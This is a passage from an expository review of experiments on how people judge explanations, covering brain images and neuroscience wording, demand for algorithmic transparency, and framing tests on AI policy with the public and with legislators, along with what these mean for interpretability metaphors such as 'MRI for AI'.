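Bonezzi and colleagues propose that people project their own reasoning onto other humans but not onto software. For example, someone who imagines how she would judge a defendant assumes that a judge does much the same. In a second experiment with 400 people, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that they are bad at it. Participants told that people are good at it rated their understanding of a judge higher (4.64 against 3.76), but their ratings for the algorithm hardly differed (3.96 against 3.99). People's ratings of their own understanding also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

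This manipulation could lower ratings of the judge without any projection, because a judge is also a person and participants had read that people are bad at the task. A third experiment asked some of its 400 participants to write about how they differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm, and this removed the radiologist's advantage. But participants who wrote about a radiologist probably thought of medical school, and may have lowered their ratings because they remembered how much a radiologist knows. The experiments are therefore consistent with the projection account but do not establish it, and Bonezzi and colleagues expect that other processes contribute.

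If projection does matter, it affects how people read interpretability results. Readers can recognize their own thinking in the best-known examples from Lindsey and colleagues, the step from Dallas to Texas and the planned rhyme word, so they may feel that they understand the model as they feel they understand a judge. An equally accurate example that resembled nothing people do would give them less of this feeling. The experiments on human-like wording don't settle this, because they mainly measured trust, blame and expectations of AI.

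### Whether the feeling changes use

*Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports a further experiment on trust, in which 300 participants imagined failing a video interview screening for a job and rated how much they would trust the decision. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 4.05 for a recruiter and 2.88 for an algorithm, a difference of about 1.2 points. The researchers estimate that perceived understanding accounts for 0.44 points of this difference. The remaining 0.74 must have other causes, such as a belief that software can't judge a person's character. The experiment did not randomize understanding, so even the 0.44 may arise partly because people claim to understand decision-makers they trust.

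*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people, which found that people overestimate how well they understand medical decisions made by humans. They therefore believe they understand a human provider better than a medical algorithm, which makes them more reluctant to use the algorithm. Brief explanations that made people feel they understood the algorithm better also made them more willing to use it. A poster on the same research (Cadario, 2020) adds that the explanations did not make people less willing to use human providers.

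The sixth study ran Google ads for an app that detects skin cancer, which were displayed 14,013 times. People clicked more often when the ad briefly explained how the algorithm worked. This is one of the few results in this field about behavior outside a survey. But clicking an ad is very different from following medical advice, and advertising platforms select who sees which ad, so the two ads may have reached different kinds of people.

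Cadario and colleagues found, as did Ostinelli and colleagues, that people who feel they understand an algorithm are more inclined to use or follow it. Cadario and colleagues welcome this because they start from the premise that medical AI often outperforms human providers, in which case more use is good for patients. Ostinelli and colleagues present it as a warning because they are concerned with people who follow an algorithm after learning nothing about it. People can't learn from the ad or the unread explanation whether the algorithm is accurate, so feeling that they understand it would draw them to a bad one as easily as to a good one.

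The analogous behavior is less clear for interpretability research. An ad for a skin cancer app is meant to get people to do something with the app, but a story about a microscope for AI has no such aim. The story might make readers more willing to consult a chatbot about a symptom, but researchers would not have used the microscope on the chatbot's answer. Interpretability results also usually concern one model and a few prompts, whereas the explanation in the ad was about the product being sold.

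### Public demand for interpretability

In 2013 an American named Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence based partly on an algorithm's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. Bonezzi and colleagues recount that he appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he couldn't find out how it had assessed his risk. Judges assess such risks every day without explaining how, and this rarely draws similar objections.

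Bonezzi and colleagues measured this double standard in three experiments with about 200 people each. Participants read about a decision by a person or an algorithm and rated three statements from 1 to 7, such as that the decision-maker should have to explain how it weighted the information. Higher average ratings mean a stronger demand for transparency.

| Decision | Demand when a person decides | Demand when an algorithm decides |
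|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.17 | 5.79 |
| Video interviews | 4.73 | 5.66 |
| Medical images | 5.43 | 5.77 |

All three differences are significant, but people also want a lot of explanation from humans. The differences don't match the gaps in perceived understanding in the earlier table. The understanding gap was larger for medical images than for the risk of reoffending (1.52 against 1.39 points), yet the gap in demand for explanation was only about half as large (0.34 against 0.62). Three domains with different participants are too few for a firm conclusion, but something besides perceived understanding probably affects demand. For example, people may think an algorithm needs more scrutiny because it judges thousands of people in the same way.

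None of the three statements mentioned a trade-off. Someone can agree that an algorithm should explain itself and still prefer a more accurate one that can't, so these answers don't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. Bonezzi and colleagues argue that algorithms can often outperform humans, and that holding them to stricter standards of transparency than less accurate humans may be harmful. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, objected that this argument depends on algorithms being more accurate, and that clear evidence of this in hiring, health care and criminal justice would do more to convince a skeptical public. If people only imagine that they understand judges, a legislature could also use the finding to justify asking judges to explain more instead of asking algorithms to explain less.

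The black-box metaphor reminds people that they can't see how an algorithm decides and gives them nothing to project their own reasoning onto, so they have a reason to demand an explanation. Hearing that an explanation is available may weaken that reason, because people may feel that they understand even though they know no more than before. This is an inference from separate experiments. Bonezzi and colleagues measured demand without offering anyone an explanation, and Ostinelli and colleagues report effects on understanding and reliance but not on demand. A direct test would offer people an optional explanation and then ask whether they still want the law to require more.

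Such a test would also be relevant to current law. According to Boulu-Reshef and Louafi's *Explaining Algorithms*, the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act require algorithmic decision systems to explain how they work. A company could comply by publishing a page that almost none of its customers read, and customers who knew the page existed might still feel better informed. The public is even less likely to notice gaps in an interpretability explanation, because customers can open a company's page, but checking an attribution graph takes a specialist.

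## Brain images, scientific detail and pictures of AI

Merely hearing that experts have an explanation makes people feel that they understand slightly more. News stories about interpretability research usually add a colorful diagram or a few sentences about features, circuits and scans. Psychologists have used brain research, the field from which the MRI metaphor comes, to test two separate claims about such material. The first is that a picture makes a finding more persuasive, and the second is that scientific wording does so even when it explains nothing. The effect of pictures on agreement nearly vanished in replications. The effect of irrelevant wording about the brain has held up better, mainly in making poor explanations more satisfying to laypeople.

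### A brain scan beside a news article

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007) reports three experiments with American undergraduates. In the first, students read three invented news articles about brain research, each about 300 words long. Every article drew a conclusion that its data did not support. One argued that watching television improves math skills because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. For each student, one article showed the brain activity in a brain image, one showed it in a bar graph, and one described it only in the text. Students then rated from 1 to 4 whether the scientific reasoning made sense.

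Articles with a brain image got significantly higher ratings than articles with a bar graph or text alone. Both the bar graph and the brain image made an article seem better written than text alone did, but only the brain image made its reasoning seem better.

Brain images are also more complex than bar graphs, which could explain the difference. The second experiment therefore compared brain images with topographical maps of brain activity, which are equally colorful but harder to recognize as a brain. The third used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", and asked students whether they agreed that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. Half of them saw a brain image, and half read a closing paragraph in which a researcher criticized the conclusion.

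| Experiment | Students | Comparison | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | Brain image, bar graph or no picture | 0.26 |
| 2 | 128 | Brain image or topographical map | 0.20 |
| 3 | 108 | Brain image or no picture | 0.40 |

The evidence was weaker than the three positive results suggest. In the second experiment, the test statistic (t = 1.85) gives a p-value of about 0.07 in the usual two-tailed test. In the third, the image raised agreement with the conclusion (p ≈ 0.03) but didn't affect how well students thought the headline summarized the results. The third experiment also had no other picture for comparison, so it can't show that the effect was specific to brain images.

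McCabe and Castel suggest that brain images persuade because they give an abstract mental process a physical form. They point out that the scanner records changes in blood oxygen, so it is a mistake to see the images as direct measurements of thinking. A reader could make the same mistake about an attribution graph, which researchers compute from a substitute for the model.

### Ten replications and a much smaller effect

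Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on this finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated the third experiment ten times because it had produced the largest effect. The 1,971 participants were online workers, school and university students, and members of the public. Five of the repeats used the article without the criticism and five used the version with it.

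In the original experiment, the brain image raised agreement by 0.26 points on the four-point scale. When Michael and colleagues combined the original data with their own, the estimate was 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14, p = 0.07), or roughly 0.1 standard deviations, about the same as the average effect of political metaphors. Agreement was slightly lower with the image in four of the ten new experiments and significantly higher in only one (p = 0.048). If the image had no effect, the chance of at least one significant increase in ten tests would be about 22%. In the largest replication, with 529 students, agreement was only 0.04 points higher with the image.

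The small size of the original experiment explains much of the difference. With about 54 students in each group, the gap had to reach about 0.25 points to be significant, and the published gap was 0.26. If the true gap is 0.07, an experiment of this size would find a significant result less than one time in ten, and that result would overstate the effect at least threefold. Detecting a gap of 0.07 reliably would take more than a thousand people per group. Michael and colleagues had also picked the largest of three effects to repeat, and the largest result in a set is the most likely to have been inflated by chance.

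Their replications of a wording experiment suggest that readers had not simply become more skeptical about neuroscience since the original study, because irrelevant wording about the brain still swayed them. They also suggest that the BBC article already contained so much neuroscience that an image had little to add. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, describe a direct test of this idea by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues. People rated explanations with irrelevant neuroscience more highly than explanations without it, but adding a brain image to the neuroscience text made no further difference.

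The replications measured how much people who each read one version of an article agreed with its conclusion. They did not repeat the first two experiments, in which each student rated articles with different pictures and could compare them. An image may stand out more when the reader has just seen a similar article without one. Newspaper readers rarely see two versions of the same story, so the design used by Michael and colleagues is closer to their situation. Hook and Farah, who also tested brain images, reached a similar conclusion. Munoz, writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, quotes Hook as saying that neuroscience may have special persuasive power, but that "this is not necessarily a property of brain images themselves".

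Research on ordinary graphs followed a similar course. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported an experiment with about 60 participants who read about a drug. They found that 97% of those who also saw a simple graph believed the drug would work, compared with 68% of those who read the text alone, although the graph only repeated information in the text. In 2018 Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen published four replications with 623 people. The text with the graph was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less so. The graph seemed to help people judge how well the drug worked, but only slightly. Some of the persuasion attributed to blind faith in graphs may therefore come from better understanding of the data.

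### Irrelevant neuroscience in the text

Deena Weisberg and colleagues published the standard experiment on wording in 2008. Participants read short descriptions of 18 psychological findings and rated an explanation of each from −3 to 3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who doesn't know the fact. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people judge their own knowledge better than other people's.

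The researchers then added irrelevant neuroscience to half of the good explanations and half of the bad ones. They added a statement that brain scans trace the curse of knowledge to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why people make the mistake. Good explanations still got higher ratings than bad ones. But the neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class. Among 48 experts, it did not raise the ratings of bad explanations, and it made good explanations less satisfying.

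Michael and colleagues repeated the part of the experiment with bad explanations five times, with 797 people in total, and four of the five results were significant. Across these and the original data, adding neuroscience to a bad explanation raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). As a share of the scale's range, this is almost three times the effect of the brain image. However, the neuroscience experiment measured satisfaction with an explanation, while the brain image experiment measured agreement with a conclusion.

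Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, which tested only explanations of the curse of knowledge. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one of the four explanations from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Without irrelevant neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
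|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The added sentence lowered the rating of the good explanation and hardly changed that of the bad one. Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online study with 430 people and all 18 findings. This time, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the effect weakened as expertise rose (p < 0.001). In their statistical model, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with only a high school diploma about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. It made almost no difference among people with a science degree, and it lowered ratings among those with a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field.

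Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they did not find that it helped bad explanations significantly more than good ones. They had fewer than the 1,000 participants they had planned for, so the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Ratings varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. That may be why the classroom experiment, which used a single finding, gave such a different result, and it is a reason to distrust any experiment that tests only one text.

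*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports that neuroscience evidence persuaded people only when it agreed with what they already believed, a limit that matters for disputed topics.

### Detail from a more basic science

Irrelevant neuroscience may appeal to people because they respect neuroscience, or because they like any explanation that refers to smaller parts. The second possibility matters more for interpretability research, which explains a model's behavior through its internal components. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested it in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* with findings from six fields, ordered from most to least basic: physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience, psychology and social science.

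Each finding again had a good and a bad explanation. Some participants read explanations that used only concepts from the finding's own field, while others read versions with an added detail from the next most basic field. For example, male anole lizards bob their heads more when other males are nearby. The biological explanation was that they are defending their territory, and the added chemistry was that aggression is associated with testosterone. Experts confirmed that the added details explained nothing further. Physics had no more basic field to draw on, so its added details referred to smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

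After excluding 60 people who failed attention checks, the study had 259 participants. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating was 1.26 with the added detail and 1.04 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the effect (0.02 to 0.42) only just excluded zero. When each field was analyzed separately, only psychology showed a significant effect. Four others showed a similar tendency (p < 0.10), but in social science, where the added detail came from psychology, ratings fell from 1.13 to 0.90. Participants also rated neuroscience above physics on a combined measure of rigor, difficulty and prestige.

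Hopkins and colleagues conclude that people generally prefer explanations in terms of smaller parts or more fundamental processes. Their data fit the weaker claim that people are drawn to neuroscience and don't think much of psychology about equally well, which the researchers partly acknowledge. The full journal article followed in 2016, and Ammerman reports the same general preference in Penn Today.

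Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, did not replicate the result in three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials. They suggest that the effect is weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time. In an earlier poster on the work, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) also report no difference between politicized and other topics, or between conservative and liberal participants.

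FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, from a student project that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023 (p = 0.376). This is weaker evidence because the project also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (p = 0.062), one of the strongest effects in the original, so it may not have measured people's judgments precisely enough to detect a subtler effect. Still, after three preregistered failures, the general claim that detail from a more basic science makes an explanation more appealing is doubtful. The claim about neuroscience in explanations of psychology has much better support.

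### Satisfied but not convinced

A recent meta-analysis combined 60 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience from 28 publications. Väth and colleagues describe the effect it found on laypeople as mild though highly significant. The pooled effect was 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), but results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a large positive one. The true average may be lower, because there were signs that small studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. Neuroscience in the text had a larger effect than brain images.

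In experiments where each person saw only one version, neuroscience content raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but agreement with the material by only 0.09. The meta-analysts noticed this difference after looking at the data. Eleven of the 18 results on agreement come from the original lie-detector article and its ten replications, which tested images. The low figure for agreement may therefore partly reflect the weak effect of images rather than resistance to neuroscience wording.

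In a 2014 study by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, irrelevant neuroscience raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, but it neither helped them spot a flaw in the study they had read about nor made that study more convincing to them. Ikeda and colleagues found in 2013 that brain images increased people's sense of understanding more than a bar graph did, again without improving measured understanding. A picture may therefore make people feel better informed while doing little to change what they believe.

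### Robots, glowing brains and network diagrams

These results do not apply directly to the pictures that accompany news about AI. A brain image beside an article on brain research shows what the text already describes, but a glowing brain beside an article on a chatbot adds the suggestion that the system resembles a brain. A humanoid robot suggests a body that a language model doesn't have. None of the brain experiments used an image that contradicted its article, which would be the closest equivalent.

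Two of the AI experiments described earlier varied pictures along with other features, so neither can show how much the picture mattered by itself. In the companion video by Chen and colleagues, the robot figure appeared with a narrator who described a caring friend. Silva Luna and colleagues gave one chatbot both a human portrait and a warmer style.

Heatmaps color the parts of an input that influenced a model's output, so they give readers information they may need. The red and blue loan tables in the study by Chromik and colleagues worked this way. A brain image that only illustrates the text gives readers nothing comparable to explore.

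### An MRI comparison with and without a diagram

An article that calls interpretability research an "MRI for AI" and prints no picture is closer to the wording experiments than to the image experiments. The match is loose, because the phrase describes a method, while the irrelevant sentences in the experiments were presented as part of an explanation. If the phrase works the same way, it should make readers without training feel slightly more satisfied and better informed, especially if the article explains the research badly, but it should do little to convince them that a particular model is safe. Adding technical detail about scanners would probably not strengthen the effect, since Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that jargon such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than plain references to "brain scans".

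The vocabulary of the research may matter more than the comparison. Suppose an article explains that a model refused a request "because its refusal features became active". If readers know only that these features are active when the model refuses, the sentence restates the behavior in terms of smaller parts, as the bad explanations did. It explains the refusal if researchers suppressed the features and the model stopped refusing. Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test on the "Texas" features to check their account of the Austin answer. Untrained readers may find the sentence equally satisfying with or without such a test. This is a prediction from experiments in which experts had confirmed that the added detail was irrelevant, whereas details about features can be highly relevant.

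The effect to expect from a diagram depends on what readers can learn from it. Michael and colleagues note that pictures help people understand a mechanism when they connect to something familiar, as a drawing of a bicycle pump does. A colored patch on a brain scan may be no more useful than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know what the frontal lobes do. An attribution graph that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" is much easier to follow, so its effect may not be as small as that of brain images.

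Readers might learn from the graph which step the researchers claim to have found, which would improve their understanding, but they might also mistake it for the whole computation. If the results on brain images apply here, the graph will affect how well readers think they understand more than whether they accept the article's conclusion. A researcher who asks only about agreement would then find almost no effect and could wrongly conclude that the graph was harmless.

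## Policy judgments: framing tests on the public and on legislators

In the brain experiments, irrelevant scientific detail raised people's satisfaction with an explanation more than their agreement with its conclusion. Support for a law is a further step, because people can accept a claim about AI and still disagree about what a government should do. Researchers studying opinion on AI policy have mostly varied which benefits, dangers or values a text stresses. They have rarely varied metaphors or recruited legislators.

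### News articles about benefits or risks

In May 2024 researchers ran an online experiment with more than 3,000 American adults. Everyone first read a one-sentence definition of AI as the ability of computers to learn and act like humans. A control group of 1,330 then went straight to the questions. The others read a mock news article of about 400 words before answering. For 829 people the article was about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, and for 877 it was about the harm AI could do in the same areas. On education, for example, the first article described personalized teaching and the second described the risk that students would no longer learn to write.

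The table shows how far each article moved average answers on seven-point scales, compared with the control group.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Future effects of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No decrease | +0.21 |
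| Scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The published text gives identical estimates and p-values for the second and third rows, so one of the two may be a copying error.

The risks article lowered expectations of AI almost four times as much as it raised support for regulation. The p-value for regulation (0.008) implies an effect of roughly 0.1 standard deviations. That is about the average effect Brugman and colleagues found for political metaphors, although participants in this study read a whole article of warnings. The researchers had also predicted that the benefits article would reduce support for regulation, but it didn't. People who become more optimistic about AI don't seem to conclude that it needs less oversight.

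The control group isn't strictly comparable with the other two. The survey ended automatically for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, the article groups ended up about 35% smaller than the control group, and the people who remained in them were probably more patient readers. This matters less when comparing the two article groups, whose expectations of AI ended up 1.2 points apart.

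Shorter messages have had smaller effects. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) had people read one sentence about the promise or the dangers of AI, accompanied by pictures. Support for developing AI was 59% after the positive sentence, 55% after the negative one and 58% among people who read neither. The 2024 researchers note that their articles combined many claims, so they can't say which ones changed people's minds. Each participant also read only one side, whereas newspaper readers usually see both.

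Warnings may raise support for regulation so little because many people already favor it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged possible regulations whose features varied at random. On average they preferred safety over innovation, government authority over private authority, and international rules over national ones, whatever AI was used for. Participants judged different rules rather than different descriptions of the same rule, so this was not a framing experiment, but it suggests that texts stressing the dangers of AI often agree with what people already want.

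### Messages written for advocates

The largest set of tests on the public comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues. Its toolkit for advocates, organizers, communicators and policy leaders, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), is based on research reported in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) and a methods supplement. The institute wanted messages that make people see AI as a human product that can reproduce society's biases, and it counted a message as successful if opinion moved toward that view.

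Of the 8,255 participants FrameWorks reports, 7,867 took part in its randomized survey experiments. The others gave short interviews, joined focus groups or answered a pilot survey. The institute tested 32 messages in three survey waves, and participants had to keep each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds.

| Kind of message | Interviews and focus groups | Survey experiments |
|---|---|---|
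| Metaphors | Amplifier, steroids, telescope, film plot, credit score, rigged game, router saw | Amplifier, shredder, echo, data mining |
| Values | Fairness, civil rights, justice, human rights | Fairness, rights, justice, collective responsibility, government responsibility |
| Issues and explanations | Health insurance, policing, child welfare, corporate power | AI in everyday life, biased data, human involvement, a rigged system, control of personal data, a better future |

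The telescope metaphor is the closest to the microscope metaphor, but it describes AI itself and not the study of AI. In the interview text, a telescope enlarges an image but can also distort it, as AI enlarges and distorts the biases in its data. "A microscope for AI" does not include distortion in the comparison. FrameWorks tried the telescope metaphor on some of the first 50 interviewees and did not include it in the surveys.

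After reading, survey participants answered questions about bias in AI, misconceptions (such as the idea that AI can feel emotions), the importance of the issue, and their confidence that government, companies or society could reduce bias. They also said how much they supported policies including independent audits of training data, a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm, and a federal commission to regulate AI.

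### What the advocates' messages changed

FrameWorks compared each group with a control group that read nothing and reported the differences as percentage changes. Its published graphs show these results:

| Message | Belief | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data ("garbage in, garbage out"), two versions | AI is unbiased | About −3% for both |
| Biased data, two versions | Biased AI, including generative AI, causes harm | +2.8% to +7.2% |
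| Human involvement in AI, with and without a passage on human bias | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| Amplifier | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| Amplifier | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| Echo, with a passage on powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

In the two echo messages, the metaphor had little effect alone. Both say that people's biases or interests are "echoed" in AI results, and the second adds that society is unbalanced and that AI serves those who control it. The effect on concern about generative AI was more than three times as large with this addition, and only one of the two results is marked as significant. FrameWorks recommends the echo metaphor "when tied to systems of social power", but the claim about power may account for most of the effect. No message stated the same facts without a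 metaphor, so the effect of a metaphor can't be separated from the effect of the statements around it.

The echo and amplifier messages in FrameWorks' third wave are almost identical apart from the metaphor, so FrameWorks could have learned something about metaphor by comparing them. It compared each message only with the group that read nothing. That group hadn't spent time on the subject, and people who read a message may have repeated what it had just told them, as viewers of the companion video may have done.

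The number of tests is also a problem. If participants in every wave answered all five sets of questions, 32 messages give at least 160 comparisons with a control group. Even if no message had any effect, about eight of these would be significant at the 0.05 level, and about four of them would go in the direction FrameWorks hoped for. The graphs show twelve estimates chosen to support the recommendations. Five appear to be significant at the 0.05 level, and another four only at the 0.10 level. With roughly 225 people per message, the surveys could reliably detect differences of at least about 0.26 standard deviations, so they would also have missed many small effects.

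None of the graphs shows support for policy, although FrameWorks measured it. The institute tells advocates that concrete examples of harm help people see regulation as a matter of social justice, but the supplement has no numbers on whether any message made people more willing to regulate AI companies.

The tests are also older than their publication date suggests. According to the supplement, the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so the first wave came before ChatGPT, and many participants would have had little experience of what people now call "AI". The supplement also describes focus groups from August 2023 as helping to shape the surveys, so its dates can't all be right.

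In a FrameWorks Institute pilot survey of 250 people, those who read a definition saying that AI finds patterns in data but lacks human awareness focused less on AI as a conscious being. In interviews, some people who had feared that AI might take over seemed reassured. The institute considers this an improvement because it regards such fears as a misconception that distracts people from present harm. Someone who thinks AI might escape human control would see the same result as a sign that the message makes people complacent. The institute also warns that the definition may strengthen the belief that AI is objective.

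### Racing China

Politicians and companies often describe AI development as a race between the United States and China. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested messages about this race on Americans. They told all participants that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. Some participants read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles. The first said the US should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

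Participants then said whether the US should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on this experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports that only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, though the chapter doesn't include the base for this percentage. The message about staying ahead changed neither answer, although it is the closest to what politicians say.

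Only one of the two warnings worked, although both made the same claim about war. The speaker, the quotation or chance may explain the difference. If no message had any effect and the six tests (three messages on two questions) were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be about 26%.

Because everyone read that a race was beginning, the experiment can't show how the race metaphor affects people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of one. It measured opinions on military spending and cooperation, not on domestic rules for AI companies. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), which means many people didn't see investment and cooperation as alternatives. An argument that racing requires less regulation depends on people accepting this kind of trade-off.

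*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported in April 2026 that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI regulation even if the US might lose its lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems to show the opposite, but its survey asked 2,000 Americans how important leadership in AI was without mentioning any drawbacks or competing priorities. In that survey, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher on a 0-to-10 scale, and the researchers concluded that the public wants winning the race to be a top national priority.

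The polls are compatible if people want both leadership and rules. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found more moderate enthusiasm, with 43% calling American leadership extremely or very important. These surveys differ in date, sample and question, and none randomly assigned people to different descriptions of the same policy. To learn whether the word "race" reduces support for regulation, researchers would have to describe a proposed law to one group as a step in a race and to another group without that description.

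### Nuclear weapons, and analogies on paper

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how writers on AI policy compare AI with nuclear technology. Some propose an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Others want a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or a shared laboratory like CERN, the European center for nuclear research. The review's central finding is that writers use the analogy for several purposes that don't depend on AI and nuclear technology being similar.

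Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can support opposite policies. A reader who thinks of inspectors may want an international agency, while one who thinks of the Manhattan Project may want a crash program to get ahead of rivals. If an experiment tested "AI is like nuclear weapons" against a literal warning and measured only overall support for government action, both readers might say yes with different laws in mind. If it measured support for slowing down, their answers might cancel out.

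The review documents what researchers wrote but did not test whether the analogy changed any reader's opinion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* has the same limit. It argues that the race story has distorted debates on AI governance and crowded out useful policy. Its account of how the story spread may be right, but a lawmaker who already opposes regulation has good reason to adopt a metaphor that supports this position, so the metaphor could appear in a speech without having caused the vote. Documents can show that an analogy is common, who uses it and which proposals it accompanies, but showing that it changed a decision requires comparing people who heard it with similar people who didn't.

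### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023) report an experiment on American state legislators in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislators' offices, nearly every one in the country. Each office was randomly assigned one of six emails, which combined one of three approaches (a story, expert information or basic background on the organization) with one of two topics (technological competition or ethics).

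Some emails told a story, such as one about growing competition between the US and China or one about the arrest of Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly identified with facial recognition. The expert version offered facts and a fact sheet, and the control email described the organization and linked to its website. All of the emails invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021.

The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links in the email, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story than with the control email. Legislators engaged with the ethical topic as much as with the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that this was true regardless of party. Offices in better-resourced legislatures responded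 more, as did those in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI.

These percentages are relative to the control group, so their practical meaning depends on how many control offices responded. If 5% did, to use an invented figure, the expert email would have engaged 6.4% of offices and the story 6.7%, which is one or two more offices in every hundred. With about 2,400 offices per approach, the difference between the story and the expert email would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, as large as the expert email's whole effect. In this example, the experiment would show that both work better than the control but would provide little evidence about which works better. The finding that the two are equally effective is best read as meaning that neither was clearly better.

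The control email also linked to different content. A wrongful arrest is more interesting than a think tank's website, so part of the effect may reflect the link rather than how the email presented AI. The researchers measured responses by office, so in a legislature with full-time staff, an aide may have clicked. This could partly explain why better-resourced legislatures responded more.

A click shows interest, perhaps only curiosity. A legislator might read the story about Robert Williams and decide to restrict facial recognition, or look up the details to defend its use by the police. Schiff and Schiff did not measure beliefs, positions on bills or votes. Their experiment shows that a story can get a busy office to look at AI policy, which matters because legislators can't act on an issue they ignore.

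Of the experiments on AI, theirs comes closest to testing wording on officials, but its emails differed in subject as well as wording. One was about competition with China and another was about ethics. A test of wording alone would, for example, call the same interpretability method a "microscope" in one email and a "statistical approximation" in the other.

### From a click to a vote

Researchers outside AI have measured behavior closer to lawmaking. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending bills. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, legislators who got his briefings cosponsored more of the bills, publicly signing on as supporters. Legislators who shared an office with them also changed their behavior. An experiment that ignored this spread would underestimate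 the effect of the briefings, because some legislators in the comparison group would in effect have received them too.

In other field experiments, policy expertise alone did not reliably change what legislators did, so Zelizer's result may not be typical. His briefings also consisted of research findings, so his result shows that information can influence cosponsorship but not that a metaphor for the same information would.

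The Niskanen Center also describes work by Christian Fong of the University of Michigan on members of Congress who join a new committee in the middle of a term. Their usual cosponsors start voting with them more often on the committee's subjects. If lawmakers follow whichever colleague seems best informed, a metaphor's average effect on legislators may matter less than its effect on the few who specialize in AI. An experiment that sampled a whole legislature and found almost no difference could miss influence that passes through two or three committee members.

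### Whether politicians are harder to sway

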